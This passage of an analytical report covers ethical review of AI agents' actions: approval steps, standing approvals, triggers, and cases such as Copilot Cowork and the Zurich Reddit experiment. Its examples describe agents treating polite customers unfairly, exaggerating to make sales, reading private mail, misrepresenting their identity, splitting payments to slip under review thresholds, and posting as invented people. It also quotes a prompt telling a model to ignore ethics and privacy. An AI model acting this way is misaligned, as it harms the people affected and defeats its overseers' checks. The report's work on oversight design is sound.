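# Ethical review of AI agents' actions: what triggers it, how urgency changes it, and what records it leaves

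## AI agents and the institutions that review ethical cases

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Organisations use agents to send email, pay refunds, file forms and change records. Most of an agent's actions harm nobody, but some affect people who never chose to deal with an agent and have no easy way to object. In an ethical review, someone other than the proposer judges whether an action is right towards everyone it affects. Whether the action is secure, lawful or authorised is a separate question, which many organisations already have people to check.

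An organisation that wants ethical review of its agents has to decide what triggers a review, since nobody can read everything an agent does; how review changes when a decision is urgent and delay would itself do harm; and what record to keep of the decision and of what the agent then did. Committees in medicine, research and computing faced versions of all three questions before organisations used AI agents. Their experience is the nearest evidence there is, although any lesson drawn from it about AI agents is an inference.

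### How an agent takes an action

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government body, publishes guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA describes agents by their common features. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

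Suppose a furniture retailer sets up an office agent to answer complaints, and a customer writes that her table arrived with a cracked leg. A language model does the agent's planning but can only produce text. Ordinary software around the model gives it a list of tools for looking up orders, sending emails, paying refunds and closing complaints. To look up the order, the model writes a short structured request containing the tool's name and the order number. The software runs the lookup and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next request. After a few rounds, the agent has the order history and the returns policy, and the model writes a request to send a letter, specifying its text, the amount of money it offers and the address.

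The letter is only a proposal until the software runs the email tool, so nothing has happened to the customer yet. An action is a single step that an agent proposes or takes and that has an effect outside the conversation. Sending the letter and paying the refund are both actions. Looking up an order is a less clear case because it doesn't change the database, but opening someone's private file can also wrong that person.

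An approval step is a point at which the agent must stop until a person or a program allows the action. The software holds the agent's request, shows it to the approver, and runs the tool only after approval. Because the software enforces the stop, it does not depend on the model following instructions. For example, an email tool that requires approval will not send a message without it, even if the model fails to follow a written instruction to ask first. IMDA recommends enforced limits over written instructions for this reason, and suggests that the software refuse by default when no approver can be reached or when the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers.

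How often the agent should stop for approval is a design choice. IMDA describes four arrangements, and the complaints agent could run under any of them. A clerk could read and approve everything it proposes. The agent could stop only at significant steps, such as any letter that offers money, or only at critical ones, say refunds above £100. Or it could run without stopping, while a supervisor checks a sample of the sent letters on Fridays.

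IMDA also lists the kinds of action that may deserve a human decision. It includes sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data because nobody can undo them. But this applies to every letter the complaints agent sends, so the list does little to help a retailer decide which letters deserve thought. The same document warns that approvers tire of alerts, and that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

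### What ethical review asks that other reviews do not

An approval step stops the agent but doesn't specify what the approver should check. In practice, approvers are likely to check security, legality or quality, and an action can pass all three checks and still wrong somebody.

The retailer owes the customer a refund for the cracked table and pays it in full. It also lets the agent add a goodwill payment of up to £60 and instructs it to close complaints at low cost. The agent keeps a memory of earlier complaints, and over some months it has come to offer £60 to customers who threaten a bad review but £10 to those who apologise for being a nuisance, because they accept that amount. This customer wrote politely, and the agent proposes a letter offering £10.

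The security reviewer finds that the agent opened only records it may open and has the right address. The lawyer finds that the refund is correct, the letter contains no false statement, and the company is free to make or withhold the goodwill payment. The quality reviewer finds that the letter is clear and courteous and will probably satisfy the customer and close the complaint. All three approve, but the customer still gets a sixth of what a ruder person got for the same crack, because she was considerate, and she can't discover this from the letter.

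Someone could defend the letter on the grounds that shops have always given more to people who make a fuss, and that the company owes nobody a gift. An ethical reviewer might even agree, but the other three never had to consider the matter. The wrong is visible only when somebody compares the letter with the others, so an approver who sees one proposed action on the screen would very likely let it through.

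*From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a study of how people who build agents reason about ethics, uses a similar scripted scenario in which a company tells a sales agent to make as many sales as possible each quarter. The agent does so well that every seller reaches the maximum bonus. The company then learns that the agent exaggerates, presses people to decide quickly, follows up repeatedly and runs down the competition, and that customers are leaving in large numbers. The script includes a possible commercial fix, a dial that would let each client company turn the aggression up or down, and questions about where the vendor's own limit should lie and whether an agent should meet a higher standard than a human salesperson. This case is easier than the £10 letter because the harm came back to the company as lost business, whereas the retailer may never lose any money over the polite customer.

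Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, imagine an email agent that completes 95% of its tasks but opens private messages it doesn't need to read, passes sensitive information to third parties and misrepresents its identity to outsiders. They argue that the completion rate does not measure any of this. That is a fair criticism of quality measures, but a decent security or legal review would catch much of this behavior, so the example does less to distinguish ethical review from those two.

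The distinction matters because some proposals for governing agents define the task by what an agent might cost its owner. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) treats governance as a balance between completing tasks and the "legal, data-breach, reputational and other costs associated with running agents". Each rule in the paper is a function that takes the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would violate a policy. Such a rule could be an ethical one. For example, if the state of the organisation included every earlier goodwill offer, a rule could flag a letter that offers far less. But somebody has to notice the wrong before they can write the rule, and a company that looks only for costs has little reason to look for wrongs like the £10 letter, which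 saves it £50. According to an article in the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, the settings that determine when an agent hands over to a human are a sign of what a company cares about most.

### Four institutions that already review cases

A case is one proposed action, or one kind of action, put before reviewers for a decision. Four institutions handle cases in ways relevant to AI agents, though none was designed to review agents' actions.

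In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most research on human beings before it begins; other countries call it a research ethics committee. Under *IRB review of research* (2020), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, the board may approve a study, require changes or refuse. Another section, *IRB membership* (2020), requires at least five members with varying backgrounds. The Food and Drug Administration's parallel rule in the same code requires at least one member with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly nonscientific concerns and one with no other tie to the institution.

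A hospital ethics consultation service helps patients, families and staff who disagree or are unsure about treatment, but it doesn't make the decision. Under the American Medical Association's *Ethics Consultations* (2022), nobody has to accept the consultants' recommendations, but physicians who don't follow them should explain their reasoning. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* describes the team at the University of California Irvine Medical Center, which consists of several physicians, including a medical director with extra training in ethics, and members from nursing, legal and risk management, and spiritual services.

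Some technology companies have an office that reviews AI products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an Office of Responsible AI that guides product teams before release and has a Sensitive Uses programme for high-stakes cases. A Responsible AI Council, led jointly by the company's president and chief technology officer, provides senior oversight. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business.

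The US standards agency NIST defines a change advisory board (or configuration control board) as a group of qualified people responsible for regulating and approving changes to hardware, software and documentation throughout a system's life. For new systems or major upgrades, NIST suggests adding representatives of the developers, in guidance that Open Security Architecture reproduces.

The four differ in power and in distance from the people whose work they judge. An IRB can stop a study, and at least one of its members comes from outside. A hospital consultant can only persuade. Company bodies vary. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* contrasts Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions about Facebook and Instagram content bind the company, with a Microsoft committee that advises the leadership. A change board has real authority but a narrow brief. For example, Tarleton State University's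 *CM-3* requires reviewers on the university's weekly board to consider a change's effect on users, stability, security and privacy, but does not list fairness to people who never use the system.

### What exists for agents today

Reviewing whole products before release is the better established of organisations' two current practices. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases, about 30% of which involved agents. In this kind of review, reviewers would examine the complaints agent before it had written to anyone. They could ask whether an agent should set goodwill payments at all, which is worth asking early, but they could not see any drift in its offers that happened later.

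Some agents also need approval for individual actions. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, shows its actions in the conversation and requires explicit approval for sensitive ones. IMDA describes a more detailed scheme at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires when the session ends. Approval for an operating system command can be permanent for a project or for that command. CodeBuddy can ask again if a command the developer has already allowed later appears in a suspicious form. It also explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects.

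This work carefully sorts actions by what they might do to a computer. A developer who clicks "allow" is judging whether the command is safe and wanted, and has not been asked to consider third parties.

Little has been published on ethical review at levels between the whole product and the single action. The nearest working process is at the pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases. MSD grades its agents on five levels of agency, according to what they may do, which data they can reach and how closely people watch them. Agents at the lower levels get a lightweight process, those in the middle get an established AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels get a review of the company's systems architecture, with testing where appropriate. For the highest levels, MSD is also building software that enforces policy while the agent runs. An impact assessment may well cover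 ethical questions, but MSD grades agents by how much freedom they have, and the complaints agent, with a £60 ceiling and a handful of tools, would probably rank low.

Two other papers describe parts of what is missing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises organisations to find the exact decision that turns proposed work into an outside effect, such as contact with a customer, and to name the person or role that owns it. The owner then lists what a reviewer must establish before approving the work, attaches a test to each claim where one exists, and marks the claims that still need expert judgement. This engineering advice transfers fairly easily to ethical review. The retailer could test whether it has the right address, but it has no test for whether the offer is fair to the customer, and would have to work out whose judgement counts as expert. *When Agents Act Unwatched*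 (2026) likewise recommends that the record of an action identify the role that owns review, and argues that an institution's commitments matter only if they change what a particular action may do.

Two proposals do address ethics directly. *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of an agent that helps scientists analyse complex data, suggests, as a direction for research, recurring ethical reviews run from a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. If the agent under review also ran the review, the review would not meet the requirement that the judge be someone other than the proposer.

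The framework of Pallikala and Hariprasad is more fully worked out, but nobody has yet applied it to a real agent. Raters go through an agent's logs and messages and score it on five dimensions, which are preserving human control (weighted 25%), avoiding harm (25%), honesty (20%), privacy (15%) and accountability (15%). Each dimension has four or five criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points, which the raters convert to a mark out of ten, and the total is the weighted average of these marks. A score of this kind cannot replace a decision on a case, because an agent with zero for privacy and full marks everywhere else would still get 8.5 out of 10. The framework also asks raters to report the evidence along with the score, which helps, but they are still judging the agent's conduct as a whole.

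The retailer's problem differs in scale because it concerns a kind of action that the agent will repeat in thousands of letters. Someone has to decide whether the agent may base goodwill payments on how hard customers push for them, and at most companies it is hard to say whose job that would be.

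## What an approval covers: a product, a kind of action or a single action

The retailer has to decide what its reviewers will assess before it can decide who should rule on goodwill payments. They could assess the product, meaning the agent as its vendor sells it to every buyer, or the deployment, meaning that product as one organisation has set it up, with its own instructions, tools and customers. They could also assess a kind of action, such as offering goodwill payments, or a single action, such as the letter offering £10. The choice limits what the reviewers can find out.

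| Object of review | A question reviewers can answer | What they cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Should the agent tell people that an AI wrote to them? | Who will get the letters, and about what |
| Deployment | Should this retailer let an agent set payments at all? | What the agent will offer after months of use |
| Kind of action | May payments depend on how hard a customer pushes? | Which customers have circumstances that nobody planned for |
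| Single action | Is this letter right for this customer? | How the offer compares with other offers, unless someone supplies them |

Product reviewers cannot know whom a given letter will hurt, because it hasn't been written yet and the vendor doesn't know the customer. But they can require every letter to disclose the use of AI, so that no clerk has to remember to do it. A clerk who reviews single letters can see the details of each case. If a customer mentions that she bought the table for her mother's wake, the clerk may notice that the usual cheerful apology would upset her, but would still miss the pattern in the goodwill offers. For the payments problem, it is best to review the kind of action, because reviewers can ask for a hundred letters and compare them.

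### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme reviews products, features and systems built for individual customers. A case qualifies if a foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria: a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, significant physical or psychological injury, or a threat to human rights. Microsoft's examples are, in order, a system that prioritises access to healthcare, safety alert systems in factories, and computer vision in public spaces that could restrict the right to assemble. The complaints agent would probably meet none of the criteria, since losing £50 of goodwill does not change anyone's life opportunities.

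The programme has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, more than 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomy in office software, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of the custom systems were for healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth were for financial services. Reviewers of a custom system know who will use it and roughly on whom, so they come close to reviewing a deployment. These figures don't show how often reviewers refused or changed a product, so they are weak evidence of how much difference the programme makes.

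That same year, Microsoft rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that product teams must meet. The standard now separates core requirements, which apply to every AI model, platform service or application, from scenario requirements, which apply only in specific cases such as agents. The first core requirement is that a team "know" its technology by working out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for extra assessment. If a team gives a companionable chatbot a memory that lasts across conversations, the core requirements stay the same, but the team also comes under a Sensitive Interactions Policy, under which it must use techniques to prevent humanlike behaviour and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement.

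Microsoft writes in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that the split is meant to let scenario requirements evolve as capabilities and risks change. It also argues that governing agents means looking beyond any one model or application to the interactions among models, tools, data and people. This fits the complaints agent, whose unfairness came from the combination of a memory, a payment tool and customers' manners.

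The rewritten Standard also has a new Deployer Chapter, for cases where Microsoft uses another company's AI application or offers it on its own sites. Teams first check whether the planned use is sensitive, which requires review, or restricted, which rules it out. They then assess the risks of the application in practical use, and record the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. The retailer, which bought its agent, could copy this chapter more easily than the rules for developers. A deployment review can settle rules for a particular use. For example, Microsoft's personnel department uses Copilot to draft answers to employees' questions. Because those questions involve sensitive data, the department restricts access and leaves the final wording to a human adviser. A reviewer of the underlying product could not have set these rules, because most buyers use the product for something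 else.

### Copilot Cowork: one product review and many user approvals

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, went through Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses. The key risks they identified were users getting past the model's safeguards, hidden instructions in material the agent reads, harmful content and inaccuracy. Most of these concern security or quality, but two of the resulting safeguards protect people other than the user. Cowork refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics, and it tells recipients that its output is AI-assisted. It makes sense to set both safeguards for the whole product, because they are right whoever the recipient is.

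Microsoft leaves much of the rest to its customers. In its *Application card* for Cowork, a public description of the product's uses and limits, Microsoft tells users to avoid uses that could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, including access to credit, employment and housing. This advice repeats the programme's own first criterion. Microsoft also asks organisations to make sure that people affected by consequential decisions can understand and appeal them. If a manager has Cowork send rejection emails to job applicants anyway, the manager both requests and approves the emails, so nobody else considers the applicants.

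How much the manager approves is also unclear, because Microsoft's documents describe it differently. Its *Copilot Cowork overview* says, "You approve each action before it happens." But the transparency report says that an action that sends or modifies content needs approval only if the user did not already give permission in the initial instructions, so something has to judge what those instructions permitted. Documentation for the preview version describes a button that approves one action, a "Don't ask again" menu option that skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation, and an "Approve All" button for when several requests are waiting. For recurring tasks, Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* says the agent may ask for approvals during setup so that the task can later run unattended.

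These options are reasonable, since few people want to confirm the same Monday report every week. But with them, a Cowork user often approves a kind of action while looking at one example or none.

### Standing approvals and their limits

A standing approval allows a whole kind of action in advance, within stated limits. One example is the "standard change" in ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running computer services. A standard change is a routine, low-risk change, such as replacing a failed disk, that follows a documented procedure. The people who authorise changes assess the procedure once, and technicians then carry it out without asking again. If someone alters the procedure, it needs a new assessment.

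This works because one disk replacement is much like another. Letters to customers vary in content, recipient and effect, so a standing approval for an agent has to put limits on whatever varies. For the retailer, with invented numbers, it might read as follows:

> The agent may offer a goodwill payment of £10 to £60 for furniture that arrives damaged. The amount depends on the damage and the delay, never on the customer's tone or threats. The agent may send up to 150 offers a week, with a limit of one per customer per year. A person handles any customer who mentions illness, bereavement or debt. This approval ends after six months.

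The opening sentences set the scope. It has to include the grounds for the amount, because a price range alone would have allowed the unfair £10 offer, which was within the £60 ceiling. Software can enforce the price range, but one letter doesn't show whether the customer's politeness lowered the offer. The retailer would have to check that by comparing offers to polite and angry customers with similar damage.

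The volume limit caps the harm from a mistake that nobody has noticed yet, and it can also reveal a problem. If the agent reaches 150 offers by Tuesday, either a lot of furniture is breaking or the agent has changed its behaviour, and somebody should find out which. The yearly limit per customer counts what each customer receives. This matters because separate approvals can add up. Five departments could each hold a standing approval to send one reminder a day, and a customer who owes money to all five would get five reminders a day, even though each approval looked harmless on its own.

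The approval excludes customers dealing with illness, bereavement or debt because the reviewers had ordinary customers in mind when they approved the letters. This limit is the hardest to enforce, since the agent has to recognise these customers from what they write, and some won't mention their situation. The expiry date forces someone to look again at a decision that everyone has stopped thinking about, but it only helps if renewal involves reading some of the letters. Otherwise, the owner of the process will just click "renew".

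By this measure, Cowork's "Don't ask again" has one strong limit, which is that it lapses when the conversation ends. Microsoft presents this as a way to contain the damage from a permission given too freely. The option's scope is looser, since Microsoft's description contains no limit on how many messages may be sent or who may receive them. If "similar actions" covers all emails, a user who chooses the option when thanking a colleague has also approved the next email in the same Cowork conversation, which may go to an unhappy client.

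Approvals for recurring tasks are useful only if they outlast the conversation, so they deserve more care. Cowork can also start a task when something happens, such as an email arriving from a named customer, which means the user sets up the response before the message exists. In *(Co)work in Progress*, Microsoft's running log of Cowork releases, ilyagrebnov (2026) writes that these tasks draft for approval by default and that the user decides how much autonomy to give each one. That seems the right default, since a standing approval for replies to unknown messages has hardly any limits.

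### Precedent, and the trouble with small differences

A precedent is an earlier decision that reviewers consult when they decide a similar case. Unlike with a standing approval, somebody still decides the new case. IBM uses precedents in its AI ethics process, according to Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, which summarises a case study by the research firm Gartner. Each business unit has a representative who assesses proposed uses of AI, deals with the low-risk ones and sends the others to a central AI Ethics Board. The guidelines for these assessments include lessons and next steps from uses that the board has already reviewed, and a list of uses that require the board's approval. An organisation with agents could keep a list like this as well as a list of pre-approved uses.

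The argument for following precedent is that like cases should be decided alike. Two customers with the same cracked leg have the same claim on the retailer, and if one gets six times as much, the retailer should be able to explain why. Precedent also makes reviewers give reasons, since anyone departing from an earlier decision must identify a difference and explain why it matters. It also saves time, which matters a lot when an agent produces thousands of cases.

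But no two cases are exactly alike, and reviewers can't tell from the principle alone which differences matter. The company lawyer saw the £10 and £60 letters as alike because both were lawful gifts under the ceiling, but the polite customer would see them as very different. An agent also repeats a bad precedent much faster than a committee could, so a careless first decision does more damage.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose reviewers approve a payment of £40 for a cracked leg. The next crack is slightly shorter, and £35 seems close enough to the precedent. The one after that is in a less visible place, so £30 seems fine. If each offer may fall £5 below the last, the sixth case after the original can end at £10 without any single decision looking wrong. In general, if reviewers tolerate a difference of *d* between one case and the next, then after *n* cases they can be up to *n*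 × *d* away from what they originally approved.

Reviewers can prevent this kind of drift by comparing each new case with the original decision instead of the latest one. The gap then never exceeds *d*, however many cases there are. If the original decision goes out of date, for example because prices have risen, reviewers should replace it openly with a new decision and new reasons. Harms can still build up across cases that really are alike, such as the five daily reminders, and only a limit on the total will catch those.

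### Changes that should reopen a case

Reviewers approve an agent as it is on a particular day. Their reasons for approving it may no longer hold if it gets a new model, gets a new tool, affects a new group of people or is used for a new purpose. Cowork has gone through at least the first three of these changes since its launch.

The application card lists two Claude models from Anthropic. Microsoft later added models from OpenAI, and Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced three more new models within one week in November. A new model can respond differently to the same instructions, so evidence about the old one is only a rough guide. One new tool, browser automation, lets Cowork fill in and submit forms on websites, where it can affect people and organisations that an email would not have reached. By August 2026, a preview version had also reached a new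 population, people with personal Microsoft accounts. Unlike office workers, these users generally have no administrator who can restrict what Cowork does.

A new purpose is the hardest change for a vendor to notice, because customers introduce it themselves. Companies can write their own skills for Cowork, and Microsoft does not validate them. A landlord could write one for answering tenants who are behind on rent, without any change to the model or the tools.

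The release log announces new features without mentioning ethical review, but they may still have been reviewed. Microsoft does review single features. Its *Principles and approach* mentions that memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot went through the Sensitive Use process.

But a full review after every change would be impractical for a product that gains three models in a week. The retailer could instead keep fifty old complaints that reviewers have already decided, including some difficult ones, and run each new model on them before the switch. The standing approval continues if the new model makes the same offers, and the case reopens if it offers less to polite customers. This only tests for problems that somebody has already thought of, so a new tool or a new population would still need a new review.

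Software can also detect some changes without anyone reporting them. The retailer could store the model's name, the list of tools and the agent's instructions with the approval, and have the payment tool stop working under that approval when any of them differs. This check can't detect that people have started using the agent for something else, so the approval also needs an owner who must report it. US rules for research on human beings give that duty to the researchers, who must follow the approved plan until the IRB approves a change, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to participants.

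### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

A study of AI persuasion is a harder case for these ideas. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) says the experiment ran between November 2024 and March 2025. Nobody told the people posting that some of the arguments came from an AI. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

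Swissinfo reported that the researchers took the plan to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, as one of four studies and the only one with AI bots. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that the project as a whole was about AI's potential to reduce polarisation in political discourse. According to a university statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university added that such assessments are recommendations without legal force, and that the researchers are responsible for their own projects.

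The researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments from the start. When they wrote to the moderators in March 2025, they said the study was approved and gave an approval number. They acknowledged the breach and apologised, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

According to CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the moderators' public account, the researchers also changed the experiment while it was running. The ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to personalised arguments, for which a second AI model inferred a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their past posts. The moderators say the researchers did not consult the commission first. The university's published statements do not address whether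 they did.

The moderators filed a complaint. The commission's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, that the commission would review studies more strictly in future and coordinate with online communities beforehand, and that it had no legal authority to block publication. The commission also considered the risks minimal and the insights important, and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported at the time that the university stood by its approval. Then Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university said it would investigate the events and re-examine how it had assessed the study.

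The committee could tell from an outline that forum users would not know what was happening to them, which was the main problem. It asked that users be informed and that the rules be followed, which would have prevented most of the trouble, but it had no power to make this advice a condition. The moderators quote the researchers as citing a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has fully defined each study, and they call this provision open to abuse. It does resemble a standing approval with a loose scope, but a narrower review might have ended the same way if the committee still could not make its advice a condition.

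A rule about reopening cases would have helped when the researchers switched to personalised arguments, although the four kinds of change may not cover that switch. The people affected were the same, and the researchers could have said that the purpose was too. The profiling model was a new tool, but a team in a hurry might have called it a better way of writing the same comments. The biggest change for the forum's users was that someone was now compiling their personal characteristics in order to persuade them. New information about people therefore belongs on the list as a fifth kind of change. It would also apply to the retailer if the complaints agent began looking up customers' incomes before deciding what to offer.

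Reading every comment did not solve the problem either. The researchers told the moderators that they had manually checked each one to make sure it was not harmful, so a person reviewed each of the agent's actions. But the reviewers were the same people who wanted to post the comments, and they were checking for harmful text. A sympathetic comment from an invented rape survivor may seem harmless to a reader who doesn't know that the survivor is invented. The bioethicist Samia Hurst makes the point in Horizons that people who take part in a study are providing a service and have to be informed of the risks even when those are low, which applies equally to all the comments.

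The profiling model's prompt contained a false approval. 404 Media reported that it described the users as having given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, and included the instruction "do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". No user had agreed to anything, and the model had no way to check. Anyone who writes an agent's instructions can insert a false approval, so approvals should be stored where the software that runs the tools can look them up, and a sentence in a prompt should never count as one.

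## Criteria that send an action to ethical review

The researchers on Reddit read every comment before posting it, but the retailer's agent writes too many letters for people to read them all, so the retailer needs triggers. A trigger is a rule or judgement that sends an action to review. An action that sets off no trigger goes ahead unreviewed. A trigger can depend on whether the action is on a list, how large some number is, whether the action affects people who never agreed to deal with the agent, how new the action is, or whether somebody has doubts about it. The table gives an invented example of each kind.

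| Kind of trigger | Sample rule for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Listed category | Review any message to a police force, court, regulator, credit agency or employer. |
| Numerical threshold | Review any goodwill offer below half the median offer for similar damage over the past three months. |
| People who never agreed | Review any action that makes a claim about a person who has not agreed to deal with the agent, uses information about them or changes what happens to them. |
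| Novelty | Review the first twenty actions that involve a new tool, a new type of recipient or a new type of claim. |
| Doubt | Review any action that a reviewer, an employee or the agent thinks may wrong somebody, if they give a reason in one sentence. |

A standing approval would exempt the actions it covers from every rule except the rule about doubt. If a clerk thinks an approved kind of letter is wronging people, her concern should still be taken seriously despite the approval.

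### What each kind of trigger catches and misses

A list of categories is the easiest trigger to enforce. Software can check the address on a message without interpreting its contents, and a clerk who has read the list knows in advance which actions will be held. If the agent proposes to report a customer's unpaid balance to a credit agency, the report waits for review, however small the balance. Microsoft's three criteria for sensitive uses are also a list, written for whole products. But a list covers only what its writers thought of, and nobody at the retailer thought of politeness. It also stops harmless actions, such as asking the police for the reference number of a stolen van. And it is easy to evade by using an unlisted recipient. For example, the agent could pass the unpaid balance to a debt collector, who then tells the credit agency.

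A numerical threshold can catch a wrong that no single letter reveals, if it measures the right thing. The sample rule stops any offer below half the median, so it catches the £10 offers to polite customers when the median is £60. But if seven customers in ten are polite, the median is £10, and the rule stops only offers below £5. Comparing each offer with the highest tenth would catch the £10 letters. It would also stop seven letters in ten, which is inconvenient but correct, because all of those offers are too low. The retailer would probably discover the problem with the median rule only by testing it on old letters.

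Thresholds are also easy to game, because anyone who knows the number can avoid crossing it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress eventually made it a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. Banks must also add up each customer's transactions for the day, and a retailer with a limit on payments would need to do the same. Otherwise, an agent that remembers which payments went through quickly could start splitting payments, even if nobody intended it.

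The rule about people who never agreed would catch some small cases that the list and the threshold miss. Suppose a customer writes that her neighbour took in the table and cracked the leg, and the agent proposes a letter asking the neighbour to pay. The sum is small and neighbours are not on the list, but the neighbour has never bought anything from the retailer and may not have touched the table. The rule would not cover the polite customer, because she wrote to the retailer herself. It is also very broad, since many complaints mention a driver, a spouse or a previous clerk, and a literal reading would send all of them to review.

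Agreement is also easy to manufacture. The retailer could add a line to its terms of sale in which buyers accept automated handling of complaints, and the Zurich researchers wrote in a prompt that people had consented. The retailer should therefore count a person as having agreed only if they knew that an agent was involved and could have refused without losing anything they were owed.

A novelty criterion can catch actions that nobody listed, because it requires no theory about which actions do harm. However, it depends on how the organisation describes actions. If software only counts uses of a tool, it will treat a web form accusing a courier of theft as familiar once the agent has submitted other forms to book couriers. Novelty also can't catch a wrongful practice that has become routine, as the £10 offers do after a few months. The sample rule covers twenty actions because a single harmless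 one would otherwise make a recipient familiar, but someone could still get around it by first sending a regulator twenty thank-you notes.

Doubt is a useful criterion when an action satisfies every other rule but still looks wrong to someone who knows the context. For example, a clerk who notices that a cheerful apology will upset a grieving customer needs somewhere to send the letter. But people who are confidently mistaken don't have doubts, and neither do people who have seen the same unfair letter every day for a year. Managers can discourage doubt without forbidding it, for example by complaining about the backlog whenever someone raises a case. A clerk with a grudge can also flag everything a colleague asks the agent to do. Requiring a one-sentence reason takes little effort and makes both problems easier to spot.

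### Rules already in use

Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human beings, whether an activity needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) depends mostly on the definitions of "research" and "human subject". The rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, although many universities apply it more widely. Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses or generates. An activity that isn't research, or has no human subjects, doesn't need IRB approval.

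Suppose the retailer offers £10 or £60 at random for the same crack, to find out which amount closes complaints more cheaply. If an economist did this with federal money for a paper on bargaining, it would count as research with human subjects. If the retailer does it to save money and keeps the results to itself, the definition doesn't cover it, even though the customers get the same letters. A company could therefore adopt a definition that staff can apply quickly, but the definition shouldn't depend on purpose, because most of what agents do to people isn't meant to produce generalisable knowledge.

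The Common Rule's third definition, minimal risk, mainly affects how thorough the review is. Risk is minimal when the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. Ethicists disagree about whose daily life should set the standard, since some people live with much more danger than others. The definition is also difficult to apply to agents because they can repeat a small harm many times. An agent could send ten thousand unfair letters for a shop without any single letter exceeding minimal risk, because one such letter is an ordinary harm.

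In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 told federal agencies to treat a use of AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also lists uses that agencies should presume are high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to high-impact uses, such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight, and to stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

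Combining a general test with a presumptive list is sensible, because the list covers the obvious cases and the test covers those that nobody listed. The weak point is the phrase "principal basis". If an agent ranks benefit claims and an official approves the top hundred each morning, the agency can argue that the official's judgement is the basis for the decisions, even if the official never changes the order. The test also applies to a use of AI as a whole, so it can show that an agent handling benefit claims needs review, but not which of its letters do.

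Singapore's IMDA framework comes closer to setting criteria for single actions. It has no legal force of its own, but it suggests four groups of checkpoints at which a person should approve what an agent does. The first is high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law. The second is irreversible actions, which include every letter the complaints agent sends. The third is unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The fourth is limits that users set for themselves, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

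These checkpoints are triggered by listed categories of action, novelty or thresholds. None of these triggers depends on whether the people affected ever agreed to deal with the agent. Limits set by users protect other people especially poorly, because a user who is willing to take large risks may be risking other people's reputations.

*Agentic Accountability*, a 2026 proposal, would sort agents' actions into four tiers by their stakes and by how easily someone can reverse them. Both criteria are useful, but they can conflict. Nobody can unsend a thank-you email, but little is at stake. Freezing a customer's account is reversible, but she may miss her rent before anyone reverses it. Someone also has to decide whose stakes count. To the retailer, the £10 letter looks trivial and easy to correct, since the company could send another £50 next month. But the customer will never know to ask for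 the money, so in practice nobody will correct the letter.

### The false homicide tip in Philadelphia

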